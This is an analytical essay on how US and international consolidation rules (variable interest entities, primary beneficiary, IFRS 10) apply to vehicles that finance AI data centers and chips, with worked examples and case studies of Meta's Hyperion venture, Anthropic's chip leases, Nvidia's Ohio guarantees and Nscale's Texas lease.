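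Finding these mismatches is difficult because companies don't always name each other. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Broadcom named Anthropic when it announced the supply of computing capacity in April, but referred only to "a customer" when it described the financing of the leased racks. They identified the customer by matching the racks and the five-year term with earlier announcements. Some contracts can't be found in official filings at all. CoreWeave issued a press release about a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors did not find the deal in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings. CoreWeave may have included it in a larger total, which is enough for CoreWeave's investors but doesn't show which lab is using which machines.

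## When a company must consolidate a vehicle it does not own

An accountant applying ASC 810 asks four questions to decide whether the lab must consolidate the financing vehicle that owns its chips. Is the vehicle a legal entity? Does the lab have a variable interest in it? Is the vehicle a variable interest entity (VIE)? Is the lab the vehicle's primary beneficiary? If any answer is no, the lab normally consolidates the vehicle only if it holds a majority of the vehicle's votes.

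### Is there a legal entity?

BDO's *Control and Consolidation Under ASC 810* (2024) defines a legal entity as any legal structure that holds assets or conducts activities, such as a corporation, a partnership or a trust. The financing vehicle in the example is a legal entity, but a row of racks that an operator owns directly is not, so a lab that rents those racks has to assess the whole operator. However, an accountant may have to separately assess a "silo", a part of a VIE whose assets are essentially the only source of payment for particular debts.

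US rules exempt many operating businesses from the VIE analysis. According to the FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), the exemption doesn't cover an entity that mainly leases assets to a single customer, or one that acts almost entirely on behalf of the company doing the analysis. A vehicle that leases only to the lab therefore can't use the exemption, while a neocloud with many customers often can.

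### What counts as a variable interest

A variable interest is a financial stake whose value rises and falls with an entity's net assets. Deloitte's *Identifying a Variable Interest* separates the contracts that create an entity's gains and losses from those that absorb them. Shares and loans absorb them, because shareholders and lenders lose money if the entity's assets collapse in value.

Under an ordinary lease, the tenant owes the same rent whether the chips hold their value or become worthless, and the vehicle bears the risk that the tenant won't pay. A tenant with an operating lease on market terms therefore has no variable interest in the vehicle, unless another arrangement exposes it to the vehicle's gains or losses.

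A company that leases equipment from a vehicle can acquire a variable interest in it by guaranteeing the equipment's residual value. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company leases equipment for 36 months at $10,000 a month and guarantees that it will be worth at least $25,000 at the end. The lease alone would not give the company a variable interest, but the guarantee does, because the company now bears part of any fall in the equipment's value. An option to buy the equipment at a fixed price also creates a variable interest, because it lets the company take gains that would otherwise go to the owner. PwC also lists renewal options at rents that may differ from the market, and rent paid in advance, which is in substance a loan to the vehicle.

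A finance lease is itself a variable interest. Deloitte compares it to a total return swap, a contract that passes an asset's gains and losses from one party to another.

A guarantee, purchase option or finance lease usually counts as a variable interest in an entity only if the assets it covers make up more than half the value of everything the entity owns. If the vehicle owned $5 billion of chips and leased them to several labs, a guarantee covering one lab's $2 billion of chips would not be a variable interest in the whole vehicle, unless that lab had another stake in it. Pooling several labs' chips in one vehicle can therefore exclude each lab from the consolidation analysis, though the accountant would still have to check for silos.

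A lab that promises to cover the losses of the vehicle's investor or lender, rather than those of the vehicle itself, may still have an implicit variable interest in the vehicle. Deloitte reports that SEC staff told companies in 2005 to ask whether they made such a promise with the entity's formation in mind, and why they made it to an investor rather than to the entity.

Structuring the contract as a service does not always prevent a company from having a variable interest in the vehicle. A supply agreement under which the customer reimburses the supplier's actual costs is generally a variable interest, because it protects the supplier's investors from cost increases. A lab that reimburses the vehicle's electricity costs under a service contract may have a variable interest, while a tenant paying a fixed market rent has none.

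### When an entity is a VIE

In an ordinary company, the shareholders lose money first, keep whatever is left after the debts, and hold the votes. Votes are then a reasonable guide to control. An entity is a VIE if its design breaks this pattern in any of five ways:

- The equity is too small to finance the entity without other support that ranks below its main debts.
- The shareholders lack power over the activities that matter most to its results.
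- Somebody protects the shareholders from losses.
- Somebody caps the shareholders' returns.
- The votes are out of proportion to the investors' financial stakes, and the entity acts almost entirely for an investor with few votes.

The accountant decides whether an entity is a variable interest entity (VIE) when the company first becomes involved with it. Later losses don't turn the entity into a VIE, but a change in its contracts might.

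Suppose the vehicle in the example has equity of 3% of its assets, the proportion that once let Enron leave such entities out of its accounts. An investment fund provides this $60 million, and lenders provide the other $1.94 billion at 8%. The lab chooses the hardware and leases all the chips for four years at the market rent of $500 million a year. When the lease ends, the vehicle will still owe its lenders about $386 million. The lab guarantees that the chips will then be worth at least $400 million.

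The fund manages the vehicle, which means it hires the operator, arranges any refinancing, and decides whether to sell the chips or lease them to someone else after the lab's lease ends.

This vehicle is clearly a VIE because it needs the lab's guarantee to borrow so much on so little equity. Without the guarantee, if the chips were worth $100 million after four years, the fund would lose its whole investment and the lenders would lose $286 million. The lab has a variable interest both because it provides the guarantee and because the lease is a finance lease, since the guarantee raises the present value of the lab's commitments to 97.5% of the chips' value.

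### Who is the primary beneficiary

The primary beneficiary of a variable interest entity (VIE) must have power over the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance, and must bear losses or receive benefits that could potentially be significant to the VIE. The second condition is easy to meet, and several parties often meet it, but according to the FASB, no more than one can have the power. The primary beneficiary need not be a shareholder, and could be a lender or a guarantor (FASB, 2015).

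To find the important activities, the accountant identifies the risks that the vehicle was set up to take and pass on to its investors, then works out which decisions affect those risks most and who makes them. A vehicle that owns mortgages, for instance, requires almost no decisions until a borrower stops paying. In one of the FASB's cases, a loan servicer chooses how to deal with defaults and also holds the shares that take the first losses. The servicer consolidates the vehicle even if no borrower has defaulted, because its power over defaults counts even before it is used.

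The main risk in the chip vehicle is how much the chips will be worth after four years. The lab's credit is also a risk, but nobody manages it for the vehicle until the lab misses a payment. The most important remaining decision is therefore whether to sell or re-lease the chips.

A party that can dismiss the manager on its own and without a reason may be the one with power. If several parties have to act together, the accountant ignores their right. In an FASB example, a majority of the senior lenders can dismiss an investment manager at any time, but no single lender has enough votes, so the manager still has the power. A right to dismiss the manager only for bankruptcy or breach of contract is merely protective.

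In another of the FASB's cases, two drinks companies each own half of a joint venture. If every important decision needs both companies' consent, neither consolidates the venture. If one company makes the drink and the other sells it, and neither needs the other's approval, the accountant has to decide which activity matters more, and the company in charge of that activity consolidates. So the companies can avoid consolidation by sharing power only if each accepts a real veto by the other.

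The FASB treats helping to design a variable interest entity (VIE) as a sign that a company had the opportunity and incentive to give itself power over the entity, though helping does not by itself give the company that power. A financial stake much larger than the company's stated powers would suggest is a similar warning sign. The lab took part in the design by choosing the hardware, so the accountant has a reason to read the other contracts closely.

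A company can't avoid consolidation simply by giving its powers to a related party. For this purpose, related parties include affiliates and "de facto agents", such as the company's own officers, a business that depends on its financial support, or an investor that borrowed its stake from the company. Suppose a manager has power but too small a stake to be the primary beneficiary, and a related lab has the stake but no power. Under BDO's flowchart, the lab is the primary beneficiary if the vehicle does substantially all its business for the lab. If the two are under common control, the primary beneficiary is instead whichever one the accountant judges to be more closely associated with the vehicle.

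### The change from losses to power

Before 2009, the lab would have had to consolidate this vehicle. Under FIN 46(R), the revised version of the rule the FASB issued after Enron's collapse, the primary beneficiary was the party that would absorb most of a VIE's expected losses or receive most of its expected residual returns. If these were different parties, the one absorbing the losses had to consolidate the VIE.

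Deloitte's *Expected Losses and Expected Residual Returns* explains that "expected losses" are results below the average forecast, so even a profitable entity has them. Suppose that after four years the chips are equally likely to be worth $100 million, $400 million or $700 million. The average is $400 million, and the one-in-three chance of a $300 million shortfall makes the expected losses $100 million before discounting. The lab's guarantee covers all of them. Under the old rule, the lab would have consolidated the vehicle even though the fund gets the $300 million gain in the best case.

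Deloitte's *The Evolution Story* reports that the FASB had doubted whether an investor would accept most of an entity's risk without controlling its decisions. In practice, the calculation was complex and subjective, and companies with no power often had to consolidate. After the financial crisis, the board made power a separate requirement for financial years starting after November 15, 2009. In the example, the fund makes the important decisions, so the lab no longer consolidates.

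The new test better identifies the party that can act, but it also lets companies carry large risks in vehicles they don't consolidate. Hudson Labs' *Off Balance Sheet Special Purpose Vehicles at Meta, Micron and Others* lists several lessees in this position. The drinks company Keurig Dr Pepper had entered into 16 leases with VIEs by the end of 2024, each with a residual value guarantee, and consolidated none of the VIEs. Canadian Pacific Kansas City, a railway, has fixed-price options to buy equipment from trusts it doesn't consolidate.

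A company in this position still has to disclose its maximum exposure to loss and explain how it calculated the figure. The lab's exposure would be at least the $400 million guarantee. At a conference in May 2026, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, stressed the need for clear disclosure about AI data center financing. She said that one transaction could raise questions under several accounting topics at once, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*.

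### Changing one right at a time

Each row of the table makes one change to the example and leaves the other terms as they were.

| Change | Does the lab consolidate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | The fund decides what happens to the chips |
| The lab gives no guarantee | No | It has an operating lease at a market rent, and so no variable interest |
| The fund chooses the hardware | No | The lab has less influence than before |
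| The lab hires and supervises the operator | Probably not | Maintenance probably affects the chips' value less than the decision to sell |
| The lab may buy the chips for $400 million when the lease ends | Unclear | The lab has all the risk, but the fund still manages the vehicle |
| The lab decides when and how to sell the chips | Yes | It has both the power and a significant stake |
| The lab and the fund must agree on any refinancing, new lease or sale | No | They share power, so the fund doesn't consolidate either |
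| The lab alone can replace the fund as manager at any time | Probably | One party can remove the manager without a reason |
| The lab can replace the fund only for breach of contract | No | The right is protective |
| A business that the lab supports replaces the fund as manager, with a trivial stake | Probably | The two are related, and the vehicle acts for the lab |

The result for selling the chips follows a case in the FASB's rules about an entity much like this vehicle. The entity, which has $950 of debt and $50 of equity, buys a property and leases it to one tenant for five years. The tenant guarantees much of the property's future value and may buy it at a fixed price. If it doesn't, it must find a buyer for the entity. The tenant also maintains and operates the property, and the shareholders have no power over any of the entity's activities. In this case, the tenant consolidates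 the entity. Deloitte expects the same result for a tenant with a finance lease and similar rights.

The outcome is less clear if the lab only maintains the equipment. The FASB's case includes both the tenant's maintenance and its role in the sale, but doesn't establish whether either would be enough alone. Union Pacific, another railway in Hudson Labs' list, maintains and operates equipment that it leases from VIEs. It doesn't consolidate them because, it says, it doesn't control the activities that could materially affect the equipment's value. That argument seems at least as good for AI chips, which lose value mainly because better ones come out. Perera reports in *The Clocks on One Building* (2026) that Meta also treats remarketing and sale as decisive at its Hyperion venture.

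The purchase option is the hardest case because it leaves the fund with little to decide. The lab buys the chips if they are worth more than $400 million and makes up the difference if they are worth less. The fund's vehicle gets $400 million either way, so the fund's power to choose a buyer is worth almost nothing.

An accountant could reasonably conclude that the lab already has the power that determines who consolidates. But PwC reaches a different result for a power plant that the customer leases for 30 years and can then buy at a fixed price. Although the customer will probably buy the plant, the developer consolidates until then, because it runs the plant and the customer's future powers don't count yet. The chip fund has no comparable role during the lease, since it only oversees an operator.

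If the fund put in $500 million of equity and borrowed less, the vehicle could still be a VIE because the lab's guarantee would protect the fund from losses. The lab still wouldn't consolidate the vehicle, because the fund would continue to make the important decisions.

If the lab doesn't consolidate the vehicle, nobody may have to. BDO notes that ASC 810 doesn't require consolidation of investments that an investment company reports at fair value. If the fund qualifies as an investment company, its accounts show the value of its stake in the vehicle, and no parent reports the $2 billion of chips. The same is true when the lab and the fund share power. A regulator then couldn't find the cluster in a parent's consolidated accounts and would need the vehicle's own accounts, which may not be public.

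### The international test

The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10* has one test of control for all entities. An investor controls an entity if the investor has power over the entity, is exposed or has rights to variable returns from it, and can use that power to affect those returns. *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, a summary by the accountancy body ICAEW, defines power as the ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns. That power may come from voting rights or contracts.

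The link between power and returns distinguishes a company acting for itself from an agent acting for others, such as a manager who makes all the vehicle's decisions on behalf of its investors. Under IFRS 10, the accountant also reassesses control whenever the relevant facts change, according to IFRS Community's *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)*.

The two systems should give the same result for most rows of the table. Under both, the lab's guarantee exposes it to variable returns, but the lab lacks power as long as the fund decides what to do with the chips. Under both, nobody has sole control if two parties must act together.

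US rules and IFRS are more likely to lead to different results for an entity that isn't a variable interest entity (VIE). Suppose the vehicle had ample equity, and the lab owned 45% of its ordinary voting shares while hundreds of investors who rarely vote owned the rest. Under the US voting rules, the lab would normally need more than half the votes to consolidate the vehicle. Under IFRS 10, it might already have power over the vehicle, because nobody else could outvote it in practice. Deloitte (2024) makes a similar comparison between the VIE and voting tests within the US rules. Its guide says that the VIE test may lead to consolidation more often, because it is easier for a company to show that it has more power than others than to show that it has absolute power.

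US and IFRS rules may also disagree about related parties. A US lab may have to consolidate a vehicle because a related manager has power over it and the lab has a stake in it. Under IFRS 10, the accountant would need to show that the manager was acting for the lab. The FASB has been researching since April 2022 whether a single consolidation model could work for all US business entities. A single model would remove the need to decide first whether an entity is a VIE.

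### Controlling the chips but not the vehicle

What the lab runs on the chips doesn't affect the vehicle's income, because the vehicle has already sold their use for the four years of the lease. The lab owes $500 million a year whether it trains its best model on the chips or leaves them idle.

PwC explains the distinction with a 500-megawatt gas plant. A developer owns and operates the plant, while a utility buys all its output for 30 years and decides when it runs. If the contract is a lease, those decisions generally don't count as activities of the entity that owns the plant, because they are part of what the utility has rented. The accountant then looks mainly at operations and maintenance, which the developer controls. The developer therefore consolidates the entity, even though the utility controls how the plant is used.

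The separation depends on how the customer pays. If part of the rent varied with how often the plant ran, the utility's decisions would affect the entity's income, and the accountant would have to weigh them against the developer's. If the contract were not a lease and nearly all the money came from charges for starting the plant and producing energy, the utility's decisions might matter most. Likewise, a lab that paid for each hour of computing under a service contract might have power over the vehicle that it would lack under a fixed-rent lease, even if it ran the same jobs on the same chips.

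## Meta's Hyperion campus and other financing vehicles for AI hardware

Meta's Hyperion data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, belongs to a joint venture in which Meta holds a 20% stake. Meta manages the construction, will be the sole tenant and has guaranteed much of the campus's future value, but it doesn't consolidate the venture. The public terms are detailed enough to show how the consolidation rules apply to a real campus.

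### How the Hyperion deal works

Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold the other 80%. Under the deal, which Meta (2025) announced in October 2025, the partners agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received a one-time payment of about $3 billion from the venture.

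The $27 billion pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network connections, but not for servers. According to Perera, the rating agency S&P describes nine data center buildings with a planned capacity of 2.064 gigawatts. At the prices that Kohli and colleagues give, filling them with servers would cost roughly another $27 billion to $35 billion. Meta will have to buy or lease the servers separately, so they could appear in its accounts even though the buildings don't.

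Most of the money for the buildings comes from lenders. A company called Beignet Investor issued about $27.3 billion of notes, which it must repay gradually by May 2049. S&P rated the notes A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. The notes exceed Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the development cost, presumably because Beignet also has to pay interest before any rent comes in.

Meta's leases begin in 2029. The lease on each property has an initial term of four years, and Meta can extend it to a total of 20. The rent for the first four years is about $12.31 billion, far too little to repay the notes, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves a property that is worth less than an agreed threshold, it pays the difference, provided certain other conditions hold. The thresholds start at about $28 billion in total and fall over time.

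The lenders have planned for Meta's departure. If Meta doesn't renew its lease, Perera explains, a marketed sale must begin promptly, and the guarantee money arrives soon after the lease ends even if the property hasn't sold. S&P thinks this would repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases. It also expects the income available for debt payments to exceed those payments by a steady 12% until 2049. That requires someone to keep paying rent, but Meta's firm commitment covers only the first four years.

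### Why Meta doesn't consolidate the venture

Meta accepts that the venture is a variable interest entity, and its share of the losses could clearly be significant. In its quarterly report for March 2026, Meta put its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion. That includes its $2.37 billion equity stake, the $12.31 billion of rent and the $28 billion guarantee. The remaining $3.3 billion or so is construction funding that Meta still owes. The total overstates what Meta could lose without getting anything in return, because the rent pays for four years' use of the campus.

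Meta's case therefore rests on the other condition for consolidation, power over the activities that matter most. After considering what might affect the properties' value and the venture's ability to bring in cash, Meta concluded that the venture's results depend most on decisions about remarketing the campus, including negotiations with future tenants and sales of individual properties. Meta says it lacks the power to direct those decisions and so isn't the primary beneficiary. It doesn't consider its work as construction and property manager enough to change that.

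The rent figures support this reasoning, since the first four years' rent covers only 46% of the development cost, even before allowing for interest. The venture has to get the rest from later leases or a sale. If Meta had initially signed for 20 years, its rent would have covered most of the debt, and the choice of the next tenant would have mattered much less. But Meta would have had to record 20 years of rent as a liability when the leases began. The four-year term thus keeps Meta's lease liability small and makes resale look like the decisive activity.

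A reasonable objection is that no property will need a new tenant before 2033, while Meta manages construction, the venture's main activity until 2029. Delays and cost overruns in those years could do the venture a lot of harm. Meta's answer depends on considering the venture's whole life and on how much freedom Meta has as manager. A manager has little power of its own if it follows a budget its partner has approved, and rather more if it can choose contractors and change the design.

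### The auditor, the rating agencies and the critics

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting and gave the company a clean opinion on its 2025 accounts. It also listed the decision not to consolidate as a "critical audit matter", the label US auditors use for a significant item that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment. EY said it was hard to audit Meta's judgments about which activities matter most and whether Meta has the power to direct them.

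Jonathan Weil of *The Wall Street Journal*, who had questioned Enron's accounts in 2000, called EY's statement a red flag. Deep Quarry and McKenna disagree in *Beyond the hype*, noting that nothing in the auditing standards links a critical audit matter with questionable accounting, and that EY neither called Meta's treatment aggressive nor ruled it out. They still think investors should pay attention, because this critical audit matter was new and concerned a specific transaction. That seems right. EY's statement shows where the accounting depended on judgment and that EY thought Meta's treatment permissible, but another company with the same contracts might have been allowed to account for them differently.

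Weil argued in a November 2025 column that some of Meta's assumptions were implausible for buildings designed so closely around its needs. The power to find new tenants is worth less if few other companies could use the campus. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026) warned that the structure could understate what Meta owes. The comparison with Enron goes too far, because Meta publishes the rent, the guarantee and its maximum exposure, which let a reader work out most of what the balance sheet omits.

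Consolidating the venture might not add the $27.3 billion of notes to Meta's balance sheet. According to Meta's announcement, the debt funds part of Blue Owl's contribution, which suggests that Beignet Investor sits above the venture in the ownership structure and borrowed the money there. In that case, Meta could consolidate the venture and report the buildings, with Blue Owl's 80% as an outside shareholding, but it would include the notes only if it also consolidated Beignet. However, IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) describes Beignet as a vehicle that Meta and Blue Owl own jointly.

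In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), the rating agency Moody's criticized the US rules on leases and guarantees. It takes "reasonably certain" to mean a likelihood of more than 70%. It quotes Meta's filings to show how a tenant can leave out both the later rent and the guarantee, but accepts that companies can justifiably doubt whether they will renew. The main components in a data center last four to six years, so a company that decides to stay is also committing to buy another generation of hardware.

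Moody's also found that the rules treat a guarantee inside a lease more leniently than other guarantees. A company that gives an ordinary financial guarantee usually records the guarantee's fair value at the start. Suppose Meta saw a 40% chance of leaving after four years, with an average shortfall of $10 billion if it did. The expected cost would be $4 billion before discounting, and Meta would record a liability of about that size if it guaranteed the same risk separately. In a lease, it would record nothing until the payment became probable. Moody's wants companies to at least report how the expected payment changes over time, and says it may add some of the exposure to their debt in its own calculations.

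S&P, which Beignet had hired to analyze the deal, reached a different view of Hyperion. According to IFR, S&P wrote that the importance of such a site to Meta's business "is normally a reason to consolidate", but that the structure gave Meta enough freedom to leave. S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraisal put the campus's value well above the threshold, but it said it would keep the guarantee under review. David Gonzales, one of the analysts behind the Moody's report, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

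The two agencies assessed credit, which doesn't settle who has power over the venture. But the appraisal also affects lease classification. Meta announced the leases as operating leases, and a US customer must count its full guarantee when it classifies a lease. Suppose the guarantee's threshold is $25 billion after four years and the discount rate is 6%. The rent and guarantee together would have a present value of about $30.5 billion, more than the campus costs to build. That would be less than 90% of the campus's value only if the campus were worth more than about $34 billion when the leases begin. A high appraisal could justify the operating classification, and a fall in data center prices before 2029 could make it hard to keep. The liability would be much the same under either classification.

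US regulators have mostly spoken in general terms. Ella Karafiat, an accounting fellow at the SEC, told a conference in December 2025 that AI data centers often involve several parties. She said companies need to assess power and economic interests over the life of the entity, and to consider how much control a tenant's role in construction gives it. Deep Quarry and McKenna think a company may have asked the SEC staff for advice, but such requests aren't public. The SEC's remarks in May 2026 were about disclosure, and the FASB's project on data center financing began as research with no commitment to new rules. Lawmakers have also questioned Meta's control of the venture.

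### Resale and present use

While Meta occupies the campus, the power to resell it has almost no effect on who computes there. If the venture sold a building in 2030, the buyer would normally have to let Meta stay until its lease ended, and Meta would still choose the servers and what they run. KBRA (2026), another rating agency, finds that the largest tenants are gaining operational control of data centers, under leases that also make them pay to renew the equipment.

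Meta has a large say in when the venture can use its power over the buildings, because the venture has no empty building to offer anyone else as long as Meta renews. A critic could argue that renewal is the decision that matters most to the venture, and that Meta makes it. An accountant would probably reply that the option to renew is part of what Meta has leased, like the utility's right to run the gas plant in PwC's example. The venture can also have power without having used it, as the loan servicer does in the FASB's mortgage case.

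Meta's argument is strongest if the campus holds its value. If a property is worth more than the threshold, a good sale benefits the venture's owners, Blue Owl's funds most of all. If it is worth less, Meta pays the difference between the sale price and the threshold, so the venture's choice of buyer affects Meta most. The party that directs the sale would then have little of its own money at stake, as with the fixed-price purchase option on the example cluster. S&P's appraisal therefore supports Meta's accounting as well as its credit rating.

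The value of the power to resell also depends on how likely Meta is to leave. Moody's has a good reason to doubt that four-year tenants will always renew. But Peers reports in *Meta's Louisiana Purchase* that Meta has announced another $40 billion for the Louisiana site, and spending more there would give it more to lose by leaving.

Meta is plainly the company that can train a model at Hyperion in 2030, because it has present use of the campus. Whoever controls resale might lease the buildings to another lab in 2033 or later, and a regulator would want to know about that decision before the new tenant moved in.

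### How other deals divide the same rights

| Deal | Title | Use | Risk of loss | Power to resell | Who consolidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | A venture: Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta | Largely Meta, through its guarantee | Not Meta, by its own account | Not Meta |
| El Paso, Texas | A venture: BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% | Meta | Largely Meta, through its guarantee | Probably not Meta | Probably not Meta |
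| Chips for Anthropic | A financing vehicle | Anthropic | Broadcom for part of the rent; probably the vehicle's investors for the chips' value | Probably the vehicle's investors | Unclear |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy for the buildings | OpenAI | SB Energy, with Nvidia covering up to $105 billion after a default | SB Energy; Nvidia can require a sale after a default | Probably SB Energy |

In July 2026, Meta announced a second venture, with funds managed by the investment firm BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso (Meta, 2026). The campus should start to open in 2028. Meta is again the construction and property manager and, at first, the only tenant. The leases run for four years, with four options to extend them to a total of up to 20 years.

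At both campuses, the guarantee threshold is slightly above the debt. The El Paso venture has development costs of about $14 billion, debt of $12.5 billion and a guarantee threshold of about $13 billion. Hyperion has development costs of $27 billion, debt of $27.3 billion and a threshold of $28 billion. This suggests that the parties set the guarantees mainly to protect the lenders. At El Paso, the threshold is a little below the cost of the campus, so Meta's partner bears somewhat more of the risk there.

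Meta's announcement doesn't cover consolidation, but the terms are so similar that Meta will probably make the same argument about resale. It could also point out that it has now reached the same kind of agreement with two unrelated investors. That would be decent evidence that outsiders will pay for an 80% stake on these terms, but it wouldn't prove that they control anything important while Meta occupies the site.

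### The vehicles that buy chips for Anthropic

The vehicle behind some of Anthropic's computing power owns chips instead of buildings. It leases out racks of Broadcom's TPUs for five-year terms. Hudson Labs reported that Broadcom, a chip designer, guaranteed up to $29 billion in rent. Broadcom has also lent money to Anthropic, which adds to its exposure to the same tenant.

Under its guarantee, Meta may have to pay after leaving a building that has lost value, even if it has paid all its rent. Broadcom's guarantee instead requires it to pay if Anthropic doesn't. On the disclosed terms, the vehicle's investors seem to bear the risk that five-year-old chips will sell for very little.

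That risk is probably modest, because chips earn back their cost quickly. In the five-year version of the example cluster, the present value of the rent is about 90% of the chips' cost, leaving little to recover from a sale. If Anthropic's rent is similar, Meta's argument about resale wouldn't work for this vehicle. The vehicle's results would depend mostly on whether Anthropic kept paying and, if it stopped, on who decided what happened to the racks.

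The investor or its lenders might make that decision, and Broadcom might too if its guarantee allows it to take over the leases. That one clause could determine who the primary beneficiary is. Anthropic is unlikely to qualify, because a tenant in default rarely gets to choose the next tenant, but its lease may still put much of the chips' value on its balance sheet.

### Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio

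The largest of these guarantees covers buildings at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nvidia, describes a development of up to 10 gigawatts. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to support the first 4.25 gigawatts with a guarantee of up to $105 billion. Press reports had put the likely guarantee at about $250 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

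Ownership at the site is more divided than the phrase "build, own and operate" suggests. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, the federal government owns part of the land, which it leases out, and the gas plant that will supply most of the power. OpenAI will build and operate the computing systems inside the buildings. Naming only the buildings' owner would therefore leave out who supplies the power and who runs the machines.

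Nvidia has to make its main payment only after a long series of steps. In an article on the guarantee for the first building, Perera (2026) identifies the tenant as Vela I Holdings, an OpenAI affiliate, with another OpenAI company guaranteeing the lease. If Vela missed its rent, it would have a period to pay, followed by a period when Nvidia could pay instead. Nvidia could then check the claim and choose a remedy.

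According to The Next Web, Nvidia can take over the lease, require SB Energy to find a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while covering the project's costs. SB Energy must first try to rent out the building at the same price and then try to sell it, and Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays, but that promise wouldn't be worth much if OpenAI were insolvent.

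Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes wider support, including defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as the buildings' residual value. The cap fits that description, since it comes to nearly $25 million per megawatt, well above the highest price Kohli and colleagues give for an empty shell. The first guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, which Nvidia expects after January 2028. By November 17, 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees.

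Nvidia's choice of remedies raises a harder consolidation question than Meta's property management does. Like the FASB's loan servicer, Nvidia can decide how to deal with a default and could bear a large part of the resulting loss. If each building belongs to a separate company whose main risk is that OpenAI stops paying, deciding how to handle a default looks a lot like power over what matters most to that company. SB Energy should probably still consolidate, because it makes the construction and operating decisions over a 20-year lease and can sell a building without waiting for a default. It already expects to record lease revenue from OpenAI at another site, in Texas, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*.

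The parties also own parts of each other's businesses. Nvidia paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy. OpenAI invested $500 million in SB Energy, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports, and holds rights to acquire more shares. SB Energy warns that its board may face conflicts of interest when enforcing its rights against a tenant that is a related party. These links give an accountant reason to ask whether one party is acting for another. On the published terms, though, OpenAI's stake looks too small to give it control of SB Energy, its landlord.

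Perera found a clause that lets SB Energy sell the first building with its lease but keep the right to any later guarantee payments from Nvidia, if the buyer agrees in writing. In Perera's example, a bank that lent the buyer $80 million gets back only $75 million after a default, while Nvidia pays $10 million to the seller, which no longer owns the building. Tracing the guarantee payment would therefore lead to a company with no remaining interest in who used the machines.

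Nvidia has one power even without a default, because the buildings it supports may house only its chips. Under the lease rules, this is probably a protective right, like the syrup clause in BDO's pizzeria example, so OpenAI still directs how the buildings are used. But OpenAI can't fill them with a competitor's hardware, and Nvidia estimates that each generation of its own hardware there would mean sales of about 1.5 million chips, worth $150 billion to $200 billion.

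## Chains of leases, and the powers accounting does not count

A data center campus in Ward County, West Texas, is far smaller than Hyperion or Pike County, but at least four companies have contractual rights over it. The landlord has published the main terms, so an outsider can mostly work out who leases what from whom.

### Landlord, tenant, customer and guarantor

The landlord is Ionic Digital, which began in January 2024 under the bankruptcy plan of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius. It took over Celsius's bitcoin mines and issued its shares for the benefit of Celsius's former creditors. In October 2025 it agreed to lease its Ward County property to a subsidiary of Nscale, the neocloud that has also contracted to supply Anthropic. It mined bitcoin there until that December.

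Ionic Digital's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the SEC in June, describes the lease. Nscale gets about 50 acres and all 234 megawatts of the site's power, and must take another 89 megawatts if Ionic Digital can obtain them. Nscale is converting the site into a data center. After an 18-month ramp-up, the rent is $182.5 million a year. The lease runs to January 2037, and Nscale can extend it once, by ten years. The lease is "triple-net", meaning Nscale pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Ionic Digital manages maintenance of the electrical substation, but Nscale pays for it.

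Nscale (2025) announced that it would install about 104,000 Nvidia chips at the campus under an agreement with its customer, Microsoft. Deliveries were due to begin in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*. Ionic Digital (2026) reported with its quarterly results that by August the first data center had power and Nscale had started to pay monthly rent.

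Nscale Ward County LLC rents the site, but the chips may well belong to a different Nscale company. Nscale is borrowing up to $1.85 billion for chips and related equipment through Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, so lenders also have an interest in the campus.

Nvidia guarantees the rent for the first five lease years, up to $860.3 million. The first lease year lasts 18 months, so the guarantee runs until January 2032, when Nscale's parent company takes over as guarantor. The newsletter measuredai (2026) reports in *Neoclouds* that Nvidia gave the guarantee as part of the price of $60 million of warrants (rights to buy Nscale shares). In Ohio, Nvidia can choose among several remedies if the tenant defaults, whereas the guarantee Ionic Digital describes is a simpler promise to pay the rent.

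### Microsoft's right to step in

A step-in right lets an outsider take over a contract if one of the parties fails. If Nscale becomes insolvent, its "anchor customer" has 30 days to decide whether to take over the lease for the rest of the term. Ionic Digital doesn't name the customer in describing this right, but measuredai identifies it as Microsoft.

If Microsoft stepped in at the end of January 2030, it would get the land and buildings and owe about $1.4 billion of rent over the remaining seven years. The step-in right wouldn't automatically give it the chips. If these belonged to the borrowing company, the lenders would want their money back, and they might hold 104,000 chips in a building that Microsoft now rented. Neither could keep the cluster running without the other, so they would have a strong reason to make a deal.

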